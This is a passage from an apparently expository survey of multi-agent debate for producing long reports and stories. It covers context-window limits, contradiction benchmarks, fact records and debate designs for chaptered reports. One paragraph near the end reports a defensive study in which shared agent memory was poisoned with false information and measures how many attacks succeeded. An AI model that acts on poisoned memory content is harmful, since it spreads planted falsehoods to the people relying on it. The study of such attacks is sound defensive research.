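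A system that revises a report could use the previous draft as a checklist, but showing a model both drafts may not be enough. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with parts deleted, and the models were poor at identifying the missing parts, even though a simple program could have found them. Such a program works only if the rest of the text stays the same. When agents reword every paragraph, the system has to compare the drafts fact by fact.

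Several agents can sometimes notice details that a single model misses. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had three agents with different expert personas decide whether articles of the Japanese Civil Code support a statement. Article 102 says that if a person with restricted legal capacity acts as someone's agent, nobody can cancel the act on grounds of capacity. An exception applies when the person acts as legal agent for another person with restricted capacity. A single model missed the exception in all three attempts, while the debating agents found it and answered correctly.

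Another question required two articles. Article 253 makes co-owners share management costs, and Article 254 lets one co-owner pursue a claim against whoever takes over another's share. The single model used only Article 253, while the debating agents combined both and concluded that the new owner had to pay.

These cases are counterexamples to the idea that a group always loses detail, but the exchange between agents may have contributed little. In both cases, the first agent to speak had already found the missing clause, which could have come from the personas or just from an extra attempt. With Qwen3-8B, debate averaged 89.4 percent and a vote among three independent answers averaged 83.0 percent. However, Nguyen and colleagues sampled those answers with very little randomness, so the vote was largely among near-copies. With the stronger Qwen3-32B, the vote scored 90.0 percent and the better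 form of debate scored 88.6 percent.

Longer discussions lowered accuracy here too. On a question about who pays for the upkeep of pledged property, all three agents answered correctly in round 1. In round 2, one of them objected that the words "unless the contract provides otherwise" did not appear in the article, and the other two conceded.

L-MAD's agents also do not have to rewrite the text, the task that caused the losses in the other experiments. They answer yes or no about statutes that average fewer than 300 tokens. Several readers can help to find a clause in a fixed text, but agents who write a report by debate must also keep that clause in every later version. In DELIBTRACE, the agents' first posts together contained practically every critical fact, while GPT-4.1's final posts on a news story contained about a third. An editor would therefore have had more of the critical facts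 by working from the first posts.

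## What length does to debaters and checkers

Some of what looks like bad debating happens only because the debate doesn't fit in a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The window has to hold the instructions, everything the agent reads and everything it writes in reply. Debates over short answers usually stay well below the limit unless the models reason at great length. A debate over full drafts of a report can exceed it by the third round, and even a text that fits may be too long for a model to check thoroughly.

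### When the transcript no longer fits

Suppose three agents each write a draft of 20,000 tokens, roughly 15,000 words. One round produces 60,000 tokens, and three rounds produce 180,000 if the program keeps everything. A judge who reads the whole debate needs room for all of it. An agent about to write its third draft needs somewhat less, because it has only two rounds to read. With K agents and drafts of L tokens, an agent in round t needs room for

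(t − 1)KL + L

tokens, which comes to 120,000 + 20,000 = 140,000 here. Instructions and any reasoning before the draft come on top. The three agents together would read 540,000 tokens over the debate in order to write 180,000.

The program could instead show each agent only the latest three drafts. It would need room for 80,000 tokens in every round after the first, but in round 3 the agents would no longer see a fact that all three had dropped in round 2.

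*Beyond Symmetric Agents* reports debates that failed because the context window was too small. Some of its 23 models write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning per turn, so even exam questions led to very long transcripts. When the transcript filled the window, the agent had no room to reply and returned an empty answer, which the scoring program counted as wrong. This affected five models, all run with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated, 93 to 100 percent of the final answers were empty on three of the five tasks.

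This looked like a weakness of debate in the scores. Across 276 paired comparisons, debate trailed a vote by 1.84 points. The gap shrank to 0.30 points without the affected results, and to 0.06, about level with the vote, once the researchers had rerun them with a window of about 131,000 tokens. In the most striking case, the larger window raised Qwen3.5-27B's debate score on GPQA from 0.24 to 0.82. That is one model on one task, but anyone who saw only the first score would have blamed debate for a problem caused by a server setting.

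A length limit can also make debate look better than it is. On the hardest GPQA questions, debate at first led the vote by 3.2 points, though this could have been chance. The software had mistakenly limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens per answer instead of 40,960. Many of the independent answers broke off in mid-derivation, while debaters in later rounds could start from their peers' answers and finish sooner. With the full allowance, debate trailed by 0.6 points, which is no real difference. It therefore helps to check how many answers were empty or cut short before crediting or blaming debate for a result.

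The paper's rule of thumb is that the context window should hold agents × rounds × tokens per turn. For the three report drafts, that is 180,000 tokens, more than the largest window the researchers could run. A million-token window would hold the debate, but an agent may still make poor use of that much text.

### Listening to fewer agents

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, argue that agents lose track when they have to read everyone else. (This is a different team from the one that built the claim checker with the Trust and Skeptic agents.) In their system, each agent reads only the peers that seem likely to help it. Before each round, the program gives every possible speaker a weight for every possible reader:

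W = (C × R × I) / S.

C is an estimate of the speaker's general ability, based on the size of its model and the amount of training data. R is the speaker's average confidence in its answers so far, and I is the average difference between the speaker's past answers and the reader's. S increases with the number of exchanges the speaker has missed. The reader sees only the speakers whose weight is at least average. If two speakers differ only in I, with values of 0.1 and 0.4, the second has four times the weight and is the only one the reader sees.

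The researchers ran five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for up to five rounds. The table gives their results on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 long-input tasks from LongBench, which include answering questions, summarising and completing code.

| Method | MMLU-Pro | LongBench | Average input, LongBench (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 46.3 | 43.4 | 125,000 |
| Four methods where agents read everyone | 48.4–54.2 | 46.3–51.2 | 553,000–815,000 |
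| Two earlier methods with partial listening | 49.1–51.3 | 54.1–54.6 | 395,000–448,000 |
| CortexDebate | 58.9 | 59.6 | 321,000 |

CortexDebate leads on both MMLU-Pro and LongBench, so its lead alone is weak evidence about the effect of length. But the two earlier methods did about as well as full debate on MMLU-Pro and beat every version of it on LongBench. This suggests that having each debater read all the others starts to hurt performance when the material is long.

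Full debate still beat the vote on LongBench, but the comparison may have been unfair to the vote because some of the tasks ask for summaries, which cannot be put to a vote. Sun and colleagues also do not explain how inputs of several hundred thousand tokens fitted into Gemma 2 9B, one of the five models, which has a window of only 8,192 tokens. The reported lengths may be totals over many calls, or the program may have cut the documents short. If it cut them short, overflow could again explain some of full debate's apparent weakness.

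Letting each agent read only some of the other agents' drafts has its own risks for a report. Drafts that give opposite advice can count as similar if most of their wording matches, so an agent might never read the draft that disagrees with its own. Hearing from fewer agents doesn't protect facts either, as the chain discussions in DELIBTRACE showed.

### How contradictions grow with length

A long text also gives its author more details to keep consistent. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Most of the systems tested were single models and none used debate, so the results show the effect of length without debate.

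A checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini looks for errors in five areas: the timeline, the characters, the rules and geography of the story's world, factual details such as names and numbers, and the style. It has to quote both conflicting passages and explain why they conflict. GPT-5 had the lowest error rate, 0.11 per 10,000 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52. Errors in factual details and the timeline were the most common.

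The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to length, although the number of pairs of claims that could conflict grows much faster than the text. A long text will still probably contain at least one error. If errors occur at random at a rate of 0.52 per 10,000 words, a text of 10,000 words has none with probability e^(−0.52), about 59 percent, and a text of 50,000 words has none with probability e^(−2.6), about 7 percent.

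Li and colleagues also recorded where each fact first appeared and where the story contradicted it. The average gap was 31 percent of the story's length for geography and 30 percent for dates, or around 3,000 words in a story of 10,000. For slips in narrative perspective, such as a switch from "she" to "I", it was less than 5 percent. A check that compares only neighbouring paragraphs would therefore catch many slips in perspective but miss most conflicting dates.

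According to the paper, contradictions cluster between 40 and 60 percent of the way through a story, but its own averages are mostly lower. For six of the seven types it lists, the original fact came on average 20 to 24 percent of the way through and the contradiction 34 to 49 percent. If a contradiction were equally likely anywhere after a fact at 22 percent, its average position would be 61 percent. The models may make fewer mistakes late in a story, but the checker may also miss more of them there.

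In a test with 1,000 planted errors, five in each of 200 stories, the checker found only 55 percent, though 88 percent of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found 14 to 17 percent, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. But they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so their result is a poor measure of what a careful editor would find.

A checker could look for passages where the writing model was unsure which word to use next. In two Qwen models, this uncertainty was 12 and 19 percent higher in the contradictory passages than in the whole text. Names and numbers probably account for some of the difference, because they are harder to predict than ordinary prose whether or not they are right. A system could still use the uncertainty to decide which sentences to check first.

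### Why one reading finds too few

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended the benchmark to stories of 100,000 words. They began by having a model judge whole stories, written by an early version of their system from 20 prompts:

| Target length (words) | Contradictions reported per story | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
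| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

At the rate for the shortest stories, a 100,000-word story would have about 18 contradictions. The table shows a lower rate for longer stories, more likely because the judge leaves many problems in very long texts unlisted than because those stories are more consistent.

To correct for this, they have the program insert a marker before the last chapters, about 10,000 words from the end. In a 100,000-word story with 40 chapters, the marker comes before the last four. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if its later half comes after the marker. Plot threads that the story never resolves are an exception and count wherever they begin. The judge therefore has about the same amount of text to report on at every story length, while the earlier half of a contradiction can be anywhere in the story.

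This works only if the judge can still connect a sentence in the last chapter with one in the first. To test that, Wan and Chen planted 120 explicit contradictions, placing the conflicting statements up to 101,000 words apart. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all of them and put 119 in the right category. A weaker judge had found 93 percent in the shorter stories but only 53 percent in the stories of 50,000 and 100,000 words. Distance did not stop the stronger judge from finding conspicuous contradictions, but subtle ones may be harder to find.

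The judge also raised false alarms. The researchers inserted 24 pairs of statements that did not conflict, and it reported six of them as the type of contradiction under test. It also tended to list one planted error under several headings, about four on average.

Absolute error rates mean little outside the study that produced them. Li and colleagues found about 1 error per 10,000 words in stories written by DOME, an earlier story-writing system, while Wan and Chen found between 11 and 17. The underlying models differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the judge and its instructions. In one trial on 10,000-word stories, marking every chapter as a target nearly tripled the number of errors reported, compared with the same instructions without the markers.

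A window on the last chapters is enough to compare two writing systems, but an editor also needs to find the errors in the middle. The window could move through the document one chapter at a time, with the judge rereading everything up to the end of each chapter. For a report with five chapters of 3,000 words, the judge would read 3,000 + 6,000 + 9,000 + 12,000 + 15,000 = 45,000 words, three times as many as in a single pass. With ten windows of 10,000 words, it would read 5.5 times as many. Wan and Chen did not test this use, but the extra reading would be modest for a report of ordinary length.

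### A running record of facts

Wan and Chen's main proposal is meant to prevent contradictions during writing. Their system, NSTAgent, writes one chapter at a time from a fixed outline and a structured record of the story so far. The record has three parts:

- **Characters:** each one's current location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition.
- **Past events:** things that have happened, are not in the outline and may matter later.
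- **Future requirements:** promises the story has made to the reader, such as a clue that someone must explain.

The model does not see the earlier chapters unless it asks for them. It may search them or reread a few, and it may correct a sentence that no longer fits. After finishing a chapter it updates the record by adding or replacing single entries. The main comparison is with a rolling summary, which the model rewrites from beginning to end after every chapter. This table gives contradictions per 10,000 words:

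| Target length (words) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the record made no difference at 10,000 words but reduced contradictions by almost a quarter at 100,000. A more conservative count, which ignores repeated errors of the same type, also shows fewer contradictions with the record at that length, but the difference could be due to chance. With DeepSeek, the record had a clear advantage at every length on both counts. A 100,000-word story cost $1.32 with the record and $1.39 with the summary.

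The record accounts for only part of the gain. In a test with DeepSeek at 20,000 words, the rate rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the record. It rose to 9.8 when the model kept the record but couldn't look up or correct earlier chapters. Both versions still did better than the summary.

One of the stories shows how a summary loses facts. Its plot involves a videotape that is dangerous to people born after 1990, so birth dates matter. In chapter 13, Dr. Vale gives her year of birth as 1961. By chapter 36, the summary has her "born approximately 1963", and in chapter 38 she gives the date as 6 February 1963. The summary was more than 4,000 words long by then, so it had room for the right year, but repeated rewriting had changed it. In the version with a record, Vale was born in 1969, and every later entry about her gave the same year.

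A record also preserves mistakes. In another story, a bishop called Armitage in the opening chapter became Haldane a few chapters later. The model copied the new name into the record, and Armitage never appeared again. The system doesn't compare a new entry with the earlier text unless the model runs a search, and GPT-5.6 Luna almost never did. Wan and Chen suggest adding a step that checks each new entry against the chapters. Debate would suit this step because it does best on small, well-defined disputes, though a single checker might be enough.

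### From stories to factual reports

Names, dates and quantities recur in reports as they do in stories, so a system that rewrites its summary after every chapter could turn a yield of 45 million litres into "about 50 million", in the same way that Dr. Vale's year of birth changed. The list of future requirements also carries over to reports. If chapter 1 of the water report says that a later chapter will cover dry years, the record can keep that item open until a chapter does so, but it can't help with a topic that no chapter has mentioned as still to come.

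Stories differ from reports mainly in that nothing outside a story decides which of two conflicting statements is true. Li and colleagues' checker treats the earlier passage as the fact and the later one as the error, though an editor could fix either. In a report, the earlier chapter may be wrong, and a writer who follows the record will repeat the mistake. A record for a report would need a source beside each figure, so that an agent could settle a conflict by checking the source.

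Reports also contain intentional disagreements. If two engineering studies give different yields for the dam, a good report will probably mention both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell an intentional contradiction from a mistake. They are referring to plot twists, but conflicting studies would raise the same problem.

None of the benchmark's 19 error types covers conflicts in stance, such as the water report's conflicting advice. A record could add an entry for the current recommendation and the standard behind it. Whoever writes chapter 3 would then see "build the dam, judged by volume" before switching to judging by cost.

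The error rates themselves should not be applied from stories to reports. A model invents the facts of a story but takes those of a report from sources. Contradictions could therefore be rarer in reports, or more common where the sources disagree. Li and colleagues say they have not tested technical documentation or academic writing, among other kinds of text.

Debating from records instead of full drafts could also ease the shortage of room in a debate. By the end of one story of about 111,000 words, the record was 18,500 words long, a sixth of the text. At that ratio, the records of nine drafts of 20,000 tokens each would take up 30,000 tokens instead of 180,000. A shorter document might not compress as well, and neither study had agents debate from records. Agents that did so also couldn't see anything the records left out.

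## Ways of using debate on whole documents, and their results

Agents can debate the plan of a document, its text, a single disputed claim in it, or the finished version. Researchers have built systems for each of these, but they have seldom tested whether the debate itself makes the document better. In the most direct test, which was of feedback on finished papers, the recipients preferred the feedback produced without debate.

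### Feedback on finished papers

Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, studied 44 meta-analyses in economics, papers that pool the results of many earlier studies. Each paper's authors received three AI reports on it and ranked them by how useful they were for improving the paper. A frontier model wrote one report in a single pass, and two debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, wrote the others. The authors did not know which system wrote which report, and all three reports had the same template and length.

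The single pass beat mad-research by 0.66 rank points (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and paper-workshop by 0.57 (0.16 to 0.95). Neither interval includes zero, although the lower end of the second would be only a slight preference. If every author used each of the ranks 1, 2 and 3 once, the average ranks were about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research, compared with 2 for random ranking. Paper-workshop used about thirty times as many tokens as the single pass, so a lack of computation can't explain why it lost.

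Bias against debate is also an unlikely explanation, because Havranek and Irsova built both debate tools, expected them to win, and registered their plan before the experiment. But they compared complete tools, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the exchange between agents from that of the rest of each tool's design. Giving all reports a common length is fair in that a longer report can look more thorough than it is, but the limit may have excluded useful points that the debates had found. All the papers were finished and came from one field. The rankings also measure how useful the feedback seemed to the authors, who may not welcome correct criticism.

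AI judges would have given a different answer. Gemini, the only judge whose model family had written none of the three reports, would have ranked paper-workshop first. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's real referee report last, while authors who remembered that report usually ranked it first and never last. An AI judge's preference is therefore weak evidence that a person would find a document more useful, and this caveat applies to several of the systems below.

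Earlier work on paper reviews was more favourable to debate. D'Arcy, in *Large Language Models for Automatic Peer Review and Revision in Scientific Documents*, found that internal discussion among several copies of a model made feedback substantially better and more specific. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026) cites the MARG system, which reduced the share of generic comments from 60 percent with a single GPT-4 agent to 29 percent. MARG gives each agent some of the paper's sections because of context window limits. Current frontier models can usually read a whole paper at once, so the single-agent baseline is now much stronger.

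Ratings of other technical documents are mixed. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), six practitioners rated reports on two software test failures. The multi-agent report's median usefulness rating was 1.5 points lower than the single-agent report's for the first failure and 2 points higher for the second. Six raters and two failures are too few to support firm conclusions, and multi-agent systems don't always use debate.

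*Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026), which uses discussion among reviewers to guide the revision of AI-written research, warns that poorly validated reviews can misguide the reviser. Revision is risky even when the comments are sound. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested damaged parts of their reports that nobody had criticised.

### Debating the plan

When agents debate a plan before any text is written, the debate can't damage the text. *Debate-to-Write* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for argumentative essays. The system first gives each agent a persona with its own general beliefs about the topic, and nothing else is fixed in advance. The agents then exchange ideas and objections, rather than drafts, to form an overall plan, and the system writes the essay from that plan.

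The resulting arguments were more diverse and more persuasive, according to both automatic measures and human raters. The method combined personas, debate and planning, so this result doesn't show how much the debate contributed. Persuasiveness is also a doubtful goal for a report. Leaving out the dry years might make an essay in favour of the dam more persuasive, but it would make a report to the council worse. *Plan Dynamically, Express Rhetorically* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also uses debate for argumentative writing, so the same caution applies.

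*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) better isolates the effect of debate, in a system that plans research proposals. Each of three expert agents starts with an insight distilled from a different group of papers, and a critic assesses the proposal on five criteria. The paper compares this system with a single agent that received all three insights, chose a problem, drafted a proposal, and reviewed and revised it using the same criteria. On 30 topics, the single agent's proposals won 33.0 percent of comparisons with the full system, where ties count as half a win and 50 percent means equal quality. The single agent did worst on expected effectiveness (11.7 percent) and novelty (19.2 percent), but was about even on feasibility (51.7 percent).

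The single agent had the same information, so differences in what the experts read can't explain the gap. The discussion, the separate critic or the additional computation might explain it. This is one of the better results for debate on something longer than a short answer, but a proposal's effectiveness is a forecast, and a proposal can be novel without covering its subject.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) holds a second debate after running its experiments and before writing. An Optimist points out the strong findings, a Skeptic questions their statistical significance, and a Methodologist checks whether others could reproduce them. A synthesiser then separates the claims that the results support from those they don't. This is a sensible time to debate a report's evidence, because rejecting a claim doesn't yet mean repairing a chapter.

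### From an outline to chapters

In *AgentDisCo* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), two agents, a critic and a generator, work on the outline of a long research report. The critic scores the outline, explains the score, and lists the key points the report should cover, each with its own search queries. The generator runs the queries and revises the outline. They continue until the score passes a threshold or they reach a maximum number of rounds. A writer agent then writes the report section by section from the highest-scoring outline, using the evidence attached to each section and the text it has already written.

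In one example, the question is how many elderly people Japan will have between 2020 and 2050 and what they might spend on clothing, food, housing and transport. The critic gives the empty outline a score of 0. In the next round, it flags the part on housing as underdeveloped and writes new queries about housing for the elderly. The generator expands that part, and the system keeps the valid sources it already had.

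To preserve coverage, every source cited in the outline carries over to the next round, and the critic may change or add key points but is discouraged from deleting them. The agents in DELIBTRACE had no such list of sources and key points to return to when a fact disappeared from their posts.

Jin and colleagues tested the system on the 100 research tasks in DeepResearch Bench. An AI judge scored each report against a reference report, with 50 meaning equal quality. These are three of the results:

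| System | Overall | Comprehensiveness | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's deep research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 49.7 | 49.5 | 78.3% |
| AgentDisCo with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 51.2 | 89.1% |
| AgentDisCo with Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0 | 53.4 | 93.6% |

Changing the model raised the overall score by 2.6 points, more than AgentDisCo's 1.7-point lead over Google's agent. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also ran the agents in the middle row, so the improvement in citation accuracy is probably more informative than the small differences in overall quality.

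Jin and colleagues tested the exchange by varying the number of outline rounds, up to three, while keeping the writing method the same. Scores rose with more rounds, especially for comprehensiveness and insight. This is evidence that revising an outline can improve the finished report. But each round brings new searches, so a single agent that searched and revised for as many rounds might have gained just as much. The exchange is also a borderline case of debate, because the generator answers criticism by improving the outline rather than defending a position.

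A better plan may improve the report only slightly. In another experiment, a coding agent adjusted how the critic searches. After 20 rounds, a score for how well the queries captured the key aspects of a question had risen from 62.5 to 82.1 out of 100, but the overall score of the reports had risen only from 51.4 to 52.1. The two scales aren't comparable point for point, but finding material for a topic doesn't guarantee a much better text about it. None of these measures shows whether the chapters keep the same position.

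### Agreeing on one text

In Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, the agents discuss the text of a document directly. The document is a radiology report on a CT scan of the chest, and the roles imitate a hospital department:

1. A "resident", a model trained on scans and their reports, writes a draft from the scan.
2. Several "fellows" each revise the draft using reports on similar cases, which the system finds in different ways.
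3. An "attending" agent merges the revised drafts into one report and looks for conflicts.
4. Each fellow agrees with the merged report, proposes a correction or adds an observation, and the attending agent updates the text. This step repeats until the report is stable or the rounds run out.

The roles and the order of work are fixed in advance. After the merger, the fellows respond to one shared text, and only the attending agent rewrites it. Lin and colleagues tested the system on 1,564 scans, checking the reports for 18 kinds of abnormality. The table gives the F1 scores.

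| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Resident's draft alone | 0.219 |
| One agent, one round | 0.332 |
| Several agents, one round | 0.352 |
| Several agents, several rounds | 0.362 |
| Full system | 0.399 |

The first step, a single agent working for one round, accounts for 0.113 of the total gain of 0.180. Using several agents added 0.020, and letting them work for several rounds added only 0.010. Lin and colleagues give much of the credit to the final consensus stage, but they don't explain in the main text how the full system differs from the version with several agents and rounds. They also ran no voting baseline, which would have been easy to add because each abnormality is either present or absent, so a program could count how many fellows' drafts mention it.

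The full system's recall was 0.335, compared with 0.181 for the best earlier system. So discussion doesn't have to reduce coverage, at least when agents may add observations and the text is short. But the reports still missed about two-thirds of the abnormalities. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 didn't help (0.391 instead of 0.399), perhaps because the fellows work from the draft and the retrieved reports, so they depend on what the resident saw in the scan.

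### Repairing one chapter at a time

Another way to protect a text is to rewrite as little of it as possible. The system in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* does this without debate. It stores a report as an outline, separate chapters and a pool of dated sources. To update the report, it fetches the sources again and compares each with its stored copy. If less than 90 percent of a source's text matches, a model works out which claims have changed. The agents then revise only the chapters that need it.

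Under the instructions, if a final review finds a mistake, the agent must correct the chapter and reassemble the report. It must not edit the assembled report, because doing so could break the link between a citation and its source.

The researchers updated reports year by year from 2016 to 2025 and compared them with reports written from scratch each year. With open-weight models, the updated reports averaged 49.2 for quality, against 48.8 for those written from scratch. The overlap in wording between successive versions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 for the updated reports and 0.17 for the others. Updating also used a third fewer tokens. With GPT-5 as the lead model, the quality scores were again almost equal, at 51.3 and 51.1.

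This is good evidence that agents can edit chapters separately without lowering a report's AI-judged quality. It isn't a direct test of repairs after criticism, because the edits were compared with writing a new report, not with revising the whole text of an old one. A report's stance can also change even if most of its wording stays the same. When ten years passed between versions, updating cost 45 percent more than starting again, and the quality was slightly lower. If a debate overturns a report's thesis, a new draft may similarly be better than many small repairs.

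### Debating only what is in dispute

A system can also limit debate to questions that need it. *DOVA* (2026), a research system, uses debate only for questions that ask for an evaluation. An agent called Bull argues for a proposal and another called Bear argues against it, and each reads all of the other's earlier arguments before replying. A final step writes a balanced summary and lists, among other things, the strengths that Bear failed to rebut. DOVA gives more weight to arguments that survive several rounds, which is reasonable only if Bear is a good critic.

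Debaters also need to know that the facts are in dispute. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) examined the shared memory from which debating agents draw their facts. (This is a different team from the one that ran the debates about science-fiction stories.) Such a memory usually resolves a contradiction by returning one winning fact, so the agents never learn about the other. Passing the conflicting facts to the debate raised the F1 score by 0.340 (95 percent confidence interval 0.267 to 0.414) at the same cost. It also reduced successful attacks from 22 to 7 across the 122 items that the researchers had poisoned with false information.

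The gain at first appeared much smaller, at 0.084, because a limit on how much the memory could retrieve kept the agents from seeing three-quarters of the planted contradictions. A debate over a report could fail in the same way if the agents saw the dam's yield in chapter 1 but not the different figure in chapter 9. Although the experiment used planted contradictions and the agents were not writing a report, the result is a good reason to keep both figures until someone has compared their sources.

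### A report with twelve chapters

No published study seems to run a debate over a complete chaptered report and score both the report's stance consistency and its coverage. *AgentDisCo* comes closest, but its agents exchange outlines, and it scores comprehensiveness without checking stance. The following design is therefore inferred from experiments on its separate parts.

Suppose the city expands its water report to twelve chapters of 2,000 words each. Before drafting, the system writes one thesis: "Repair the leaks and fit meters first. Build the dam only if this frees less than 40 million litres a day by 2035. Judge each project by its cost per litre in a dry year." Every chapter's writer receives this thesis. When a chapter is finished, an agent states what it recommends and by which standard, then compares that with the thesis. This takes 12 comparisons, while comparing every chapter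 with every other would take 66. The thesis can be corrected, but only for a verified reason.

The system also needs a list of required topics, each assigned to a chapter. Several agents propose topics independently, so that none drops an idea because the others didn't mention it, and the city's engineers add their own. After each draft or repair of a chapter, an agent must quote the passage that covers each required topic. If it can't find a passage on drought, for example, the chapter goes back to its writer.

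Agents debate only when claims conflict or a checker doubts one. For example, chapter 4 gives the dam's dry-year yield as 15 million litres a day, and chapter 9 gives it as 30 million. Three agents receive both figures with their sources and debate which one describes a dry year. They may conclude that the studies disagree, in which case the report should give both figures. If they settle on 15 million, a writer corrects only chapter 9 and any other chapters that use the wrong figure. A running record of facts would identify those chapters.

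| Part of the design | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One written thesis | Chapters give conflicting advice | All twelve chapters support a wrong thesis |
| List of required topics | A topic disappears during drafting or repair | Nobody listed the topic, or the chapter barely treats it |
| Debate on disputed claims | Figures conflict, or a checker doubts a claim | Nobody disputes a false claim |
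| Repairs within a chapter | A correction damages other chapters | A correction damages the rest of its own chapter |

The choice of claims to debate affects both the amount of debate needed and the number of errors left, as an example with invented numbers shows. At the density of the investment memos described earlier, the report would contain about 1,200 factual claims. Suppose that 60 are false, and that a single checker flags 40 of those along with 80 true ones. Debating the 120 flagged claims with three agents over two rounds takes 720 turns, compared with 7,200 for all the claims. If the debates reach the right verdict 90 percent of the time, for true and false claims alike, they remove 36 false claims and 8 true ones. That leaves 24 false claims in the report, 20 of which the checker never flagged. Perfect debates would remove only the other 4, so improving the checker could help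 more than improving the debaters.

Three of the four parts in the table need no debate. To find out whether the debates are worth the computation they require, researchers would have to compare this design with one that has the same thesis, topic list and chapter repairs but settles each dispute by a vote among independent agents, using the same number of tokens.
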